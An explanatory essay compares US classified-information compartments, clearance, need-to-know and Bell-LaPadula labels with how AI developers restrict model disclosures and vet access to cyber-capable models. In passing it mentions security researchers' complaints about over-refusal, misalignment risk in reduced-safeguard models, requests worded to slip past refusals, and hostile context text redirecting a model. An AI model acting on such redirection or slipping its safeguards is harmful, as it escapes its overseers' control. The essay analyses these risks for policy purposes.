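# What Classified Compartmentalization Teaches About Restricting What AI Models Reveal

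## Clearance, need-to-know and model disclosure policies

Governments keep classified information from the public because its release could harm national security. In the United States, officials classify information by how much harm its release could do, investigate the people who want to read it, and give each reader only the part their work requires.

AI developers have recently taken on a similar job. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can explain chemistry, read a company's private files and look for security holes in software. Its developer may want a hospital pharmacist to get a fuller answer than an anonymous teenager. A model's disclosure policy sets out what it may reveal to which user, for which purpose and in which setting. The government has been writing such rules for much longer, with both successes and failures, but its experience applies to models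 only to the extent that the two systems work alike.

### Levels, clearance and need-to-know

The American classification rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An executive order is a president's directive to federal agencies, so a later president could replace these rules without Congress, though none has. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees the system, still names the order as the source of the rules. White House staff set out to overhaul the system in June 2022, but talks between agencies through 2024 produced no new policy, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The main body of secrets outside the order is nuclear weapons information, which the Atomic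 Energy Act of 1954 covers.

An official can classify information at one of three levels, depending on the damage to national security the official could reasonably expect from its unauthorized release. Confidential information would cause damage, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information "exceptionally grave damage". The Obama administration's executive order defined damage as harm to national defense or foreign relations and required the official to be able to identify or describe it, but gave no scale for distinguishing serious from exceptionally grave damage. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Lauren Harper calls the central phrase vague and wants Congress to define it strictly. Under the order, an official who has significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and an official who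 has significant doubt about whether to classify the information at all must leave it unclassified.

A clearance is an official finding that the government can trust a person with classified information up to a given level. A Top Secret clearance alone does not give its holder access to every Top Secret file. The Obama administration set three conditions for access. An agency must have found the person eligible, the person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the person must have a need-to-know, meaning that they need that specific information to perform or help with a lawful and authorized government task. An analyst who studies Chinese shipyards may hold a Top Secret clearance and still have no right to see a Top Secret file about an informant in Caracas.

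Agencies use both tests because clearance is a judgment about a person, which holds until somebody revisits it, while need-to-know is a judgment about a task. Need-to-know therefore changes with the person's assignment, and it limits the loss if the judgment about the person was wrong. The order lets agencies waive need-to-know on its own for historians, former presidents and some former senior officials. Agencies must also make classified information available "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet all three conditions. In an emergency that threatens life, an agency head may disclose it even to people who meet none of them, but must disclose as little as the emergency allows. For some especially sensitive subjects, agencies also keep a list of individually approved readers, an arrangement known as a compartment.

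### Who decides that something is secret

Original classification is the first decision that a fact is secret, and only the president, the vice president and officials with written authority can make it. The information must belong to the government or be under its control, and it must fall into one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence sources and the development of weapons of mass destruction. The official must also set a date or event at which the secrecy ends, and may not classify information to hide a crime or spare an agency embarrassment. In fiscal year 2024, agencies reported to ISOO that 1,661 officials held this authority, 694 of them at the Top Secret level.

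Almost everything marked as classified is marked through derivative classification, which means marking new material as secret because it repeats or draws on information already classified. For example, if an official with original classification authority decides that the range of a new radar is Secret, an engineer who later mentions the range in a maintenance manual must mark that passage Secret too, even though the engineer has no authority to make the original decision. The Knight First Amendment Institute cites figures of 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in fiscal 2017, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. The ratio is rough, because the agencies' data were so poor that the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) stopped publishing the counts after that year. Even a large error would not change the conclusion that a small number of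 people make the original decisions and a very large number copy them into new material.

The accuracy of the copying depends on agencies' classification guides, which list which facts in a subject are classified, at what level, why and for how long. Our engineer would look up "range" in the radar program's guide, but the guide may not contain the answer. In fiscal 2024, ISOO examined nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the military research agency DARPA, and found eight deficient. Two failed to give a level for each piece of information. Three gave no specific reasons or left the decision to the reader, which defeats the purpose of a guide. The sample is small and may not be typical. Some agencies are trying to make guides easier to use. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, has turned its consolidated guide into a searchable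 online portal for its staff, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026).

### How a model comes to answer or decline

A language model is a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights over a huge body of text until the model gets good at predicting what comes next. Whatever the model can tell a user about chemistry or French history is stored in those numbers, but unlike an encyclopedia, the model has no entry for aspirin that an engineer could look up and delete.

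A model's other source of information is its context, the text it receives with a request. This includes the user's messages, any documents the product has retrieved, and usually instructions from the company that offers the product. The same weights may serve a law firm, a homework helper and a bank, each with a different context.

Developers restrict what models reveal in two main ways. They train the model to refuse certain requests, wholly or in part, and they run a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as prohibited. Refusals come from the same weights that hold the knowledge they protect, and a cleverly worded request can sometimes draw out that knowledge without a refusal. Because the safeguard classifier is a separate system, developers can retrain it without changing the model.

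Written documents usually guide both what officials classify and what AI models disclose. OpenAI publishes the *Model Spec* (2025), which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. Anthropic's counterpart for Claude is *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Both cover far more than disclosure, and they work differently from classification guides. A classification guide instructs a person, who can look up the rule and lose the authority to classify for ignoring it. A developer uses its document as a target for training, then has to test the model to see how closely it matches. OpenAI concedes that its released models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

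These documents also establish whose instructions take priority when they conflict. In the February 2025 version, as the blogger thezvi summarizes it in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's platform rules come first, followed by the instructions of the developer who built the product, the user's instructions, default guidelines, and finally any untrusted text the model reads.

The same model can answer the same request differently depending on who is asking, why, and through which product. Suppose someone writes, "I'm a nurse. What dose of this painkiller becomes dangerous?" If the request arrives through a bare programming interface, with no company's instructions in the context, the user is probably a software developer trying the model out. A sensible policy would have the model answer plainly and advise care near the threshold. If the request comes through a hospital's tool, with instructions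 that the users are intensive-care staff, the claim to be a nurse is very likely true and the purpose is obvious, so the answer can be fuller. If it comes through a companionship app whose maker has warned that some users may be in emotional distress, the model should probably withhold the number and offer help, even though a real nurse might be asking.

Those considerations correspond fairly well to the government's conditions for access. Who is asking corresponds to clearance, and why they are asking corresponds to need-to-know. Setting corresponds to the rule that officials may handle classified material only on approved premises and systems. In its guidance on AI, for example, ISOO (2026) forbade agency staff to enter classified information into any AI system that connects to the internet. The biggest difference is in verification. An agency investigates a person before granting a clearance,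 and an official decides whether the need is real. The model in the example has only one sentence from a stranger, which anyone could type and the model cannot check. Some developers have begun to offer vetted access, in which they verify certain users in advance and give them fuller answers or stronger models, but most chatbot users have provided nothing more than an email address.

### Three things a model can reveal

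When a model is said to "leak" or "give away" information, this can mean at least three kinds of event, depending on what a stranger asks it for. The comparison with government secrets is much stronger for some of these than for others.

The information that gets the most attention is hazardous know-how held in a model's weights, such as how to grow a dangerous pathogen. It differs from a state secret in most respects. The Obama administration limited classification to information that the government owns, produces or controls, and excluded basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security. A model's know-how comes largely from textbooks, journals and websites that the developer does not own and that other people can still read. Nobody labeled it as restricted before training, and the developer may not find out that the model can explain a procedure until a tester asks.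 The developer can restrict only the convenience of having it all collected and patiently explained, but that may still be worth restricting.

A model can also reveal confidential documents in its context, such as a patient's record, a draft merger agreement, or the instructions a company wrote for its own product. Of everything a model can disclose, these most resemble classified documents, because each has an owner who can name the people allowed to read it. Software can check a user's permissions before the text reaches the model, and if the merger agreement never enters the context, no phrasing of the question will get it out. But if a developer trains a model on the agreement, some of its contents may pass into the weights, where they are no longer a separate file that software can withhold.

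OpenAI's rules reflect this difference between what the model supplies and what the user brings. According to thezvi's summary, they treat information hazards as restricted content but still let the model transform hazardous text, for example by translating it, when the user provides the text and so already has it.

Models also do skilled work. A capable model asked to find the flaw in a piece of server software may find one that nobody knew about, so before the request there was no document to mark and no fact to list in a classification guide. The person defending the server and the person attacking it will often ask for exactly the same thing, so for skilled work the user's identity and purpose matter more than the content of the answer. The categories overlap, since finding the flaw draws on know-how in the weights and on code in the context, but a rule that suits one can be nearly useless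 for another.

Even documents in a model's context are only partly like a government file, because the model composes new text from them. ISOO defines generative AI by this ability to produce "new, original content" in response to what users enter. A confidential report can therefore come out as a summary, a translation or a hint in an email, and a filter that looks for the report's own wording will miss it. Classification rules already address this problem when people restate classified information. The Obama administration defined derivative classification to include paraphrasing classified information and "generating in new form" what it contains, which also describes a model summarizing a Secret report. A person who does this must carry the marking forward and list the sources if there are several. A model can do something similar with documents in its context if its developers build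 the product that way, but it has no reliable list of sources when it answers from its weights.

A model can also infer restricted information from documents it is allowed to read. For example, an AI office assistant might have access to a manager's calendar but not to the board's papers. The calendar shows three meetings with an insolvency lawyer and a canceled round of hiring. If asked to draft a cheerful staff newsletter about the year ahead, the model may conclude that the firm is running out of money and write something that lets the staff conclude it too. This can happen even when every document has the correct permissions and none of the documents the model read contains the secret.

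Official guidance does not yet fully account for how unpredictable a language model's output can be. ISOO describes a "closed" AI system as one that does not change after deployment unless somebody modifies it. It gives pre-trained models without updates as an example and lists largely predictable output as a common feature of such systems. Output is predictable in older programs that follow fixed rules, but freezing a language model's weights does not limit what people type, and each new context can produce an answer that no one has seen before.

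## How US compartmented programs control access

The United States has two main kinds of compartment. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, sets the rules for sensitive compartmented information (SCI). ODNI's *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013) defines SCI as intelligence that concerns or comes from sources, methods or analytical processes and must stay within formal access controls.

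A special access program (SAP) can protect other kinds of secrets, such as the design of a new aircraft. Only six senior officials and their principal deputies can create one, unless the president authorizes someone else. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the information is exceptionally vulnerable or under exceptional threat, and that the usual access rules for its classification level would not protect it. They must also keep the number of programs to an absolute minimum and review each one every year.

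### Getting in

Suppose our analyst of Chinese shipyards joins a US military command. She has a Top Secret clearance, and her new job requires access to intercepted messages that belong to an SCI compartment. The Department of Defense's *Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) Administrative Security Manual* (2012, amended in 2020) sets out how she can get it. Three of the department's intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, follow separate rules.

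First, a senior intelligence official at the command must confirm that her job requires access to the messages, and may not delegate that decision further. Her rank and title do not establish a need. The department wants this settled before anyone investigates her, because unnecessary investigations waste money. It also prefers nominees who will stay in the post for more than a year.

Investigators then look into her background, unless her last investigation is recent enough. Agencies generally have to accept one another's investigations if they are less than seven years old. Officials in a separate office use the results to decide whether she is eligible. If her investigation is older but still valid and she is not yet in any compartment, a security officer interviews her about the years since.

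A SAP would require more of her. Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025), someone who already has access to the program must nominate her and justify her need in writing. She fills in a security questionnaire and must explain every "yes". If any answer worries the security staff, they compare it with current intelligence on threats before making a recommendation. A designated official decides and must record the reasons for a refusal. Some SAPs will accept a person largely because they already have access to another SAP, but those the department calls "strategic enablers" never do.

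Even a suitable candidate may not get access if the program is full. Offices can limit access with billets, which are numbered places tied to particular jobs, or with an overall quota. Computer administrators and security officers count toward the limit too. A reserve officer who also works for a contractor takes up two places, so that the department can end one kind of access without affecting the other. The Department of Defense (2013) had already told its programs to admit only the minimum number of people needed to carry them out. Landwehr (1981) explains in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* that the fewer people who know a secret, the easier it is to stop it spreading.

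The last step is the read-in, which officials call indoctrination. A security officer tells the analyst in general terms what sort of information she will see, lets her read the relevant law, and asks whether she has reservations. She then signs a nondisclosure statement. The officer may not pressure her to sign, but she gets no access unless she does. The statement binds her for life and requires her to submit her writing for review before publishing it. The government keeps the original for at least 70 years or until she dies.

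She must sign before she learns what the compartment contains, which parts of it need protection, and how to find out whether a colleague is also in it. The order matters because she can't unlearn the briefing if she then decides not to sign.

### Working inside

The analyst can now read the messages, but only in an accredited room called a SCIF, short for sensitive compartmented information facility. ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* sets the same physical and technical requirements for all SCIFs, so that one agency can rely on another's. SAPs have their own accredited rooms. Defense officials may sometimes discuss a SAP in a SCIF if everyone in the room has access to that program and nobody outside can overhear. They need further approval to store the program's papers there.

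People approved for a compartment are not entitled to everything in it. The Department of Defense expects them to seek out and share only what is essential to their assignments. Nobody checks each document, but a personnel database records when each person became eligible, what they have access to and when that access ends. A special access program (SAP) also keeps a file of each person's foreign trips, foreign contacts and any security violations.

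Employees supply much of the information in such a file. People in SAPs must report private foreign travel 30 days ahead where practical, and a visit to a foreign embassy in Washington counts as foreign travel. They must renew their questionnaire answers every year and report anything about themselves or others that might put the program at risk. If an analyst with SCI access plans to marry or move in with a foreign national, security officers weigh the value of keeping her in the compartment against the risk the relationship poses.

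### Passing information on

Suppose the analyst finds a message that would interest a customs official in another department. Even if the official has the right clearance and a good reason to read it, the analyst may not be free to send it. The agency that produced the message may have marked it ORCON, for "originator controlled". Under ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls*, she can share ORCON material within her organization and with certain headquarters and departmental staff, but needs the originator's permission to send it further. If she quotes the message in a report, the report can go only to people already allowed to receive the original, unless the originator approves others.

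Originator control also bars readers from taking investigative, operational or legal action on the information without permission. A customs official who learns from an intercept that a shipment leaves on Friday needs permission to seize it, because the smugglers might realize from the seizure that somebody is listening.

This gives the originator a good deal of power over other agencies' work, and ODNI tries to limit the resulting delays. Originators must review a request within three days and should generally answer within seven, or within 24 hours if the matter is urgent. They must justify a refusal in writing, and the requesting agency can appeal as far as the Director of National Intelligence. ODNI also tells originators to separate the facts from the details of how they obtained them, so that more people can see the facts.

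A marking works only if it stays with the information. ODNI's *Classification Management and Control Markings System* (2013) requires every paragraph of a classified intelligence document to carry its own marking. When text is reused in a new document, it keeps its classification and any control markings, such as ORCON, unless the originator consents to drop the control markings.

### Getting out

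When the analyst's duties change and she no longer needs the messages, the Department of Defense must cancel her access and debrief her. In the debriefing, a security officer reads her the laws on espionage and disclosure, reminds her that her agreement still holds, and tells her to report any unauthorized person who asks about the information. She signs a form, and the officer records the debriefing and cancels her permissions to visit other sites.

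When a person's access to a Department of Defense special access program (SAP) ends, the debriefing includes what they may put on their résumé. They must return all program material and identify the safes they had access to. If they refuse to sign, an officer debriefs them aloud in front of a witness, and the officer and witness both record the refusal. If nobody can find the person within 30 days, the officer records a debriefing in their absence and checks whether any program material is still signed out to them. People who leave their usual post for more than 180 days, even on parental leave, normally lose their access until they return.

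### Labels and who may read what

For paper documents, much of this control depends on a person with a key to a safe. A shared computer holds many people's files, so its designers need a rule exact enough for a program to apply to every request. In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) described a computer mathematically to define "security" and "compromise" precisely. Sandhu (1993) reduced their model to its essentials in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*.

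Every document has a label with two parts, a level and a set of compartments. Every reader has one too. If the reader's label is (L, C) and the document's is (M, D), the reader may read the document only if

L ≥ M and C ⊇ D.

The reader's level must be at least as high as the document's, and the reader's set of compartments must contain every compartment in the document's set. A reader at (Top Secret, {A}) would fare as follows:

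| Document's label | Level high enough? | Compartments covered? | May read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Secret, {A}) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (Secret, {B}) | Yes | No | No |
| (Secret, {A, B}) | Yes | No | No |
| (Confidential, no compartments) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reader's clearance is one level above the (Secret, {B}) document, but the reader still may not open it because {A} does not contain {B}. A higher clearance does not make up for a missing compartment. Someone at (Secret, {B}) could not read this reader's files either, so neither label is above the other.

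When someone combines material, the result takes the lowest label that covers all of it. Text that combines a (Top Secret, {A}) file with a (Secret, {B}) file is labeled (Top Secret, {A, B}), so our reader may not read it either. Any two labels have a lowest label above both and a highest label below both, which makes the ordering a lattice. Each new compartment doubles the number of possible labels, so four levels, counting Unclassified, and eight compartments give 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels. Sandhu describes a realistic military system of that size that used just 21 of them.

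### No reading up, no writing down

Bell and LaPadula's model has two rules. The first is the reading rule above, usually shortened to "no reading up". The second, "no writing down", lets a program write to a file only if the file's label is at least as high as the program's own. A program running at Secret may write to a Secret file but not to an Unclassified one.

Restricting writing helps stop unauthorized reading because a program can copy a file without its user's knowledge. Sandhu illustrates this with three users, Tom, Dick and Harry. Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a private file. Dick is loyal and would never pass it on, but he uses a text editor from Harry, who has programmed it to copy whatever Dick opens into a second file that Harry can read. Such a program is a Trojan horse, software that does its advertised job and something hidden as well. Harry gets the contents even though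 Tom set the permissions correctly and Dick did nothing wrong.

Suppose Tom's file is Secret, Tom and Dick have Secret clearances, and Harry has none. If Dick runs the editor at Secret, it can read the file, but any copy it makes must be labeled Secret or higher, so Harry cannot open it. If Dick runs the editor at Unclassified, it cannot read Tom's file. The designers do not have to inspect the editor or trust its author. But if Harry also had a Secret clearance and the same compartments, the labels would not stop him, because they only control the movement of information between different labels.

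The writing rule applies to programs, not people. Dick may know Secret facts and still write an Unclassified memo if he logs in at Unclassified, because he is trusted to leave those facts out. The rule also lets a program running at Unclassified write to a Secret file it cannot read, which could damage the file. Some versions of the model therefore let programs write only at their own level.

Both rules also depend on the labels. A program that could change a Secret file's label to Unclassified could expose its contents without writing down. Some defenders of the model assumed that labels stay fixed while in use, but McLean (1987) pointed out that the original model does not require this, and that one of the rules its inventors proposed for a real operating system violates it. He also thought that a model that never let labels change would be too restrictive. Somebody has to declassify documents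 eventually, so the system's security depends partly on who can relabel them.

### What the labels leave out

The labels don't record why someone wants a file. A compartment is a rough, permanent version of need-to-know, and within it the labels allow the same access to someone preparing tomorrow's briefing and someone who is merely curious. Landwehr warned that without stricter controls, a user could secretly browse every file at or below their clearance, which would be much harder to hide with paper files in a safe. Designers can add a list of permitted readers for each file, as the Bell-LaPadula model allows, but someone still has to judge who needs to read it.

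The model also covers neither inference from permitted documents nor signals that do not pass through files. In Sandhu's example, a Secret program repeatedly takes up and releases a large share of the computer's memory. An Unclassified program can detect the changes by requesting memory itself, so the two can use the pattern as a code. Engineers call this a covert channel. Such channels can carry several million bits per second if nobody has tried to limit them.

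The model also doesn't control what people do with information after they read it. Once an analyst has read a document, no rule in the computer can stop her from remembering its contents, repeating them in conversation or publishing them.

### What keeps people quiet

To keep people with access from disclosing secrets, the government relies mostly on the threat of punishment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) describes a mixture of criminal statutes, executive orders and agency regulations. Under the Espionage Act, someone who willfully gives national defense information to a person not entitled to receive it can face up to ten years in prison for each offense. Giving it to a foreign government to harm the United States can bring a life sentence or, in limited circumstances, death. Other laws cover particular secrets, such as codes and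 intercepted communications. One of the laws a security officer reads out at an SCI debriefing makes it a crime for federal employees to give classified information to a foreign government's agents.

A leak can ruin someone's career even without a prosecution. Agencies can reprimand employees, suspend them without pay, fire them or revoke their access, even for negligence. For someone whose profession is practiced only inside SCIFs, losing access may be nearly as bad as losing the job. The Department of Defense also treats a SAP agreement as a contract enforceable in court. It suspends the access of anyone who refuses a polygraph, but it is not allowed to deny access solely because of a routine counterintelligence polygraph.

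Day to day, the presence of colleagues probably deters leaks as much as the law does. Landwehr observed that when someone opens a safe, other people are likely to see it and to know whether that person is allowed to. They may also notice someone taking a paper file out of the safe to copy it, whereas the same person could copy a computer file at their own desk unseen. People with every approval have still leaked, but these controls give a would-be leaker several reasons to hesitate.

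### Where the rules assume a person or a document

The label comparison also works when the reader is software. ODNI has written technical rules for computers that decide who may open ORCON material, partly because local offices were interpreting the policy differently. Its *ORCON Need-To-Know Access* covers requests from people and from "NPEs", or non-person entities, such as software. The comparison requires a document with boundaries and a label, so it suits the files in an AI model's context but not the knowledge in its weights.

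The rule on writing is harder to apply to language models. Bell and LaPadula's successors trusted people, but not programs, to read Secret files and write Unclassified memos. A language model is a program, and hostile text in its context can redirect it much as Harry's hidden code redirected the editor. Yet companies want it to do work the theory reserved for people, such as reading confidential files and then writing for a wider audience. If a developer applied the rule strictly, a model that had read files from compartments A and B could write only for readers with access to both. That would be safe but would rule out many of the tasks people want an assistant for.

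Nondisclosure statements, the threat of prison and watchful colleagues are safeguards designed for human readers. A model has no career to lose, and a court cannot jail it. The people who build and use the model can still face those sanctions, but that helps only if somebody can work out which of them caused the disclosure.

At debriefing, the government asks an analyst for a lifetime of silence because it cannot remove what the analyst knows. If a model has the text only in its context, an engineer can delete the text and any saved copies, and a new session will start without it. Deletion is not enough if the developer has also trained the model on the text, and the model cannot make a binding promise to keep it secret.

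## Vetted access to cyber models at OpenAI and Anthropic

Although a court can't jail a model, a developer can vet the people who use it. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need the same skills. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company blocks most security work on the Claude models anyone can use, to limit what criminals can do with them. Security professionals who need more access have to apply for it.

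OpenAI divided its program, Daybreak, into two tiers in August 2026. Anthropic merged two programs into one in October. The first, Project Glasswing, had let organizations that secure critical software use Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable family of models for cyber work. The second had relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams.

### What Daybreak unlocks

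OpenAI's customers can use its general models without special approval to review code, write patches and think through likely threats. Daybreak Blue is for defenders whose work looks more suspicious, such as taking apart malicious software or confirming that a reported flaw is real. Daybreak Red is for penetration testers and red teams, who attack systems with the owner's permission and often need a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw.

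The effect of each tier depends on the model. OpenAI currently applies its safeguards like this:

| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
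| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Blue approval therefore has no effect on OpenAI's newer general models, though the company is working on extending it to Astra. Red approval does not automatically include GPT-6 Cyber, much as a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every compartment.

The tiers differ greatly in how much of the riskiest work their models will do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which only Red customers can use, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor had completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about the refusals.

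Blue made so little difference because it removes only the separate system that screens security requests. GPT-5.6 Sol is also trained to refuse some of these requests, and approving a user does not change the model's weights. OpenAI had to train a second model to remove those refusals. The company wrote the test and filled it with the kind of request Red is meant for, so the 2.0% is weak evidence of how useful Blue is for ordinary defense.

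### Joining Daybreak and switching it on

Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be adults with a paid plan, verify their identity, and sign in with a physical security key. A key is much harder to steal remotely than a password. OpenAI turns off password sign-in for these accounts, so a member who loses every key and recovery code may never get back in. Existing members had until October 1, 2026, to comply.

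Organizations describe their security work and name the account they plan to use. OpenAI then considers who they are, how risky the access would be, what they want it for, and whether they could "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion gives OpenAI a lot of discretion. Signing a commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

Daybreak stays off after approval until somebody enables it. An administrator first opens it to particular staff or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, the user must then turn on a switch before making a request, or the standard safeguards apply. Similarly, a person with a Secret clearance can log in at Unclassified to write an ordinary memo. OpenAI has also tightened the default for programs that call its models directly. With earlier models, a request that named no tier got the highest one available to the customer. Starting with GPT-6.1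 Terra, such a request gets standard safeguards.

Requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also come from internet addresses on an approved list. This is a weaker version of requiring the analyst to work in a SCIF.

### Anthropic's three tiers

OpenAI reserves some models for its upper tier. Every tier of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* includes the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but the company varies how much users may do with them.

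| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks, writing exploits and other offensive tools | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though reviews now take longer |
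| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference, physical damage and mass destruction of data. Approved users still run into blocks on work their tier allows.

Approval applies only to cybersecurity, just as access to a classified compartment covers only that compartment. A team with Specialized Access that asks about dangerous pathogens is subject to the same safeguards as anyone else.

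The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that existing Glasswing members will move into this tier. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test the relevant systems and list what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Similarly, officials who want to create a special access program must find that the ordinary rules for classified information would not be enough. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic directs most operators of critical infrastructure to Defense Access.

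An organization that asks for a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while Anthropic reviews the rest of the request. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

### What the companies check and what they take on trust

The strictest checks are on identity. Individuals show Anthropic a physical passport, driver's license or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations give their legal name, address and registration number.

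Anthropic also wants applicants for Red Team Access to show evidence of skill and experience. A testing firm can cite a professional accreditation or public credit for a flaw it recently reported. A company's own red team has to document the company's security program, name the team's leader, and provide something like a certification or an edited test report. Anthropic prefers links to public registries that it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually won't be enough.

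Anthropic relies on applicants' own statements for much of the rest. Organizations that want either of the upper tiers must attest that they use phishing-resistant sign-in, have staff work on devices the organization controls, restrict outbound network traffic, and carry out background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection. An applicant could lose its access for making a false statement, but the published requirements do not mention an inspection.

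Software enforces a few of these promises. Programs usually call a model with an API key, a kind of password that anyone can use if it leaks. Anthropic's console keeps Defense Access inactive if the customer's keys last longer than seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will not allow such keys. Customers must already turn them off for the upper tiers.

Anthropic's vetting is far from a security clearance. The government investigates its analysts itself, but Anthropic leaves background checks to the employer and sets no public standard for how thorough they must be. A special access program approves each person separately, whereas Anthropic approves an organization. The organization's administrators can then add anyone who belongs to the team named in the original application and meets the security requirements, without applying again.

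Banks may be a better comparison than intelligence agencies. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, likened an earlier version of Anthropic's program to the checks that banks make on customers. A bank learns what a customer normally does so that it can spot unusual activity, and it examines riskier customers more closely. Defense Access fits this description well. Anthropic can use a two-day review to establish that applicants exist and plausibly work in security, but it can't learn much about their character that way, so it relies heavily on monitoring what they do once they have access.

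### Limited places and signed terms

Anthropic's caps of 75 and 25 users closely resemble the numbered places in a special access program. The way of counting users is also similar, since every administrator of an organization takes up one of its places. If a customer exceeds the limit in Anthropic's console, all its workspaces lose access until the customer is back within the limit.

The caps apply to each customer, however, and Anthropic has published no limit on the number of customers. A hundred organizations with Red Team Access could together have 7,500 approved users. A government quota limits how many people know a particular secret, while Anthropic's caps mostly make each organization decide which of its staff need access, which is closer to need-to-know. The company advises customers to give Specialized Access only to people whose work is still blocked in the tier below, and to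 give no access to employees who don't do security work.

Both companies make customers accept terms before they start, which is the closest equivalent to being read in to a compartment. An analyst who leaves a compartment still remembers its secrets, but a penetration tester who joins Daybreak never possesses the model, so OpenAI can end the tester's use of it by cutting off access. The tester keeps any exploits the model has already written, though, and these can be copied.

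### Whether anyone checks the purpose

Both developers ask each applicant what work it needs the model for. Anthropic also wants in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the target approves every test in advance.

Neither company describes checking that approval before the model answers a request. Suppose a penetration tester has permission to attack a bank's website but points the model at a rival bank instead. The two requests could be identical except for the address. Anthropic prohibits any request with "stated malicious intent", but a careful criminal will not reveal their intent. OpenAI's switch prevents accidental use of reduced refusals, since the user must turn them on, but it does not require proof that the target's owner has agreed.

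Vetted access to cyber models resembles compartmented access in that nobody checks each request from an approved tester or each document an approved analyst opens. The main difference is how much harm can follow from misjudging someone's purpose. An analyst who reads a file out of curiosity learns something she shouldn't know, and the harm may end there, whereas a tester who gets a working exploit for the wrong target can use it the same day.

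Developers also have to worry about the model's own behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that a model with reduced safeguards carries added risk from both misuse and misalignment, where a model acts on goals its users did not intend. Classified files don't act on their own, so the rules for compartments offer little guidance on misalignment. OpenAI advises customers to run the models in isolated environments and specify which systems they may touch. It also strongly encourages users of its coding tool to turn on an automated review that can block destructive actions.

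### Serving outside clients

Security firms work mostly for clients, which complicates a system based on knowing the user. OpenAI prohibits customers from reselling Daybreak, passing requests through for outsiders, or building it into a product that their own customers use. A firm that wants to use the model for clients has to join a separate partner program, whose members include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Partners give clients their findings and repairs but not access to the model.

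Anthropic likewise limits approval to a customer's own systems by default, with an exception for independent researchers who report flaws under a program's rules. A firm needs a second approval to work for clients, and a separate one for each service or product. It can get approval for a managed service, in which its staff use Claude and send the client finished work they have reviewed. It can also apply to sell a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. Reviews take about a week. A firm that serves clients without approval can lose its place in the program.

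In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic considers direct access the most dangerous kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a patch can't ask the model for an exploit. Intelligence agencies can similarly share facts without revealing how they obtained them. Patches are safer to share than the model, though a skilled attacker can sometimes work backward from a patch to the flaw it repairs.

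These rules are also simpler than originator control, in which the agency that produced a piece of intelligence must approve its use in every later document. OpenAI and Anthropic focus on who can use the model.

### Data retention and sanctions

Anthropic requires everyone in its program to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. By default, this includes human review of requests that automated systems have flagged. Anthropic loosens its cyber safeguards by different amounts in each tier. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) correctly reports that security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for access, but overstates that access by describing it as Claude "without its filters".

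Organizations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use the whole program internally without data retention. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would let eligible organizations keep the data on cloud infrastructure they control. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support the human review, so only exempt organizations can use the program there.

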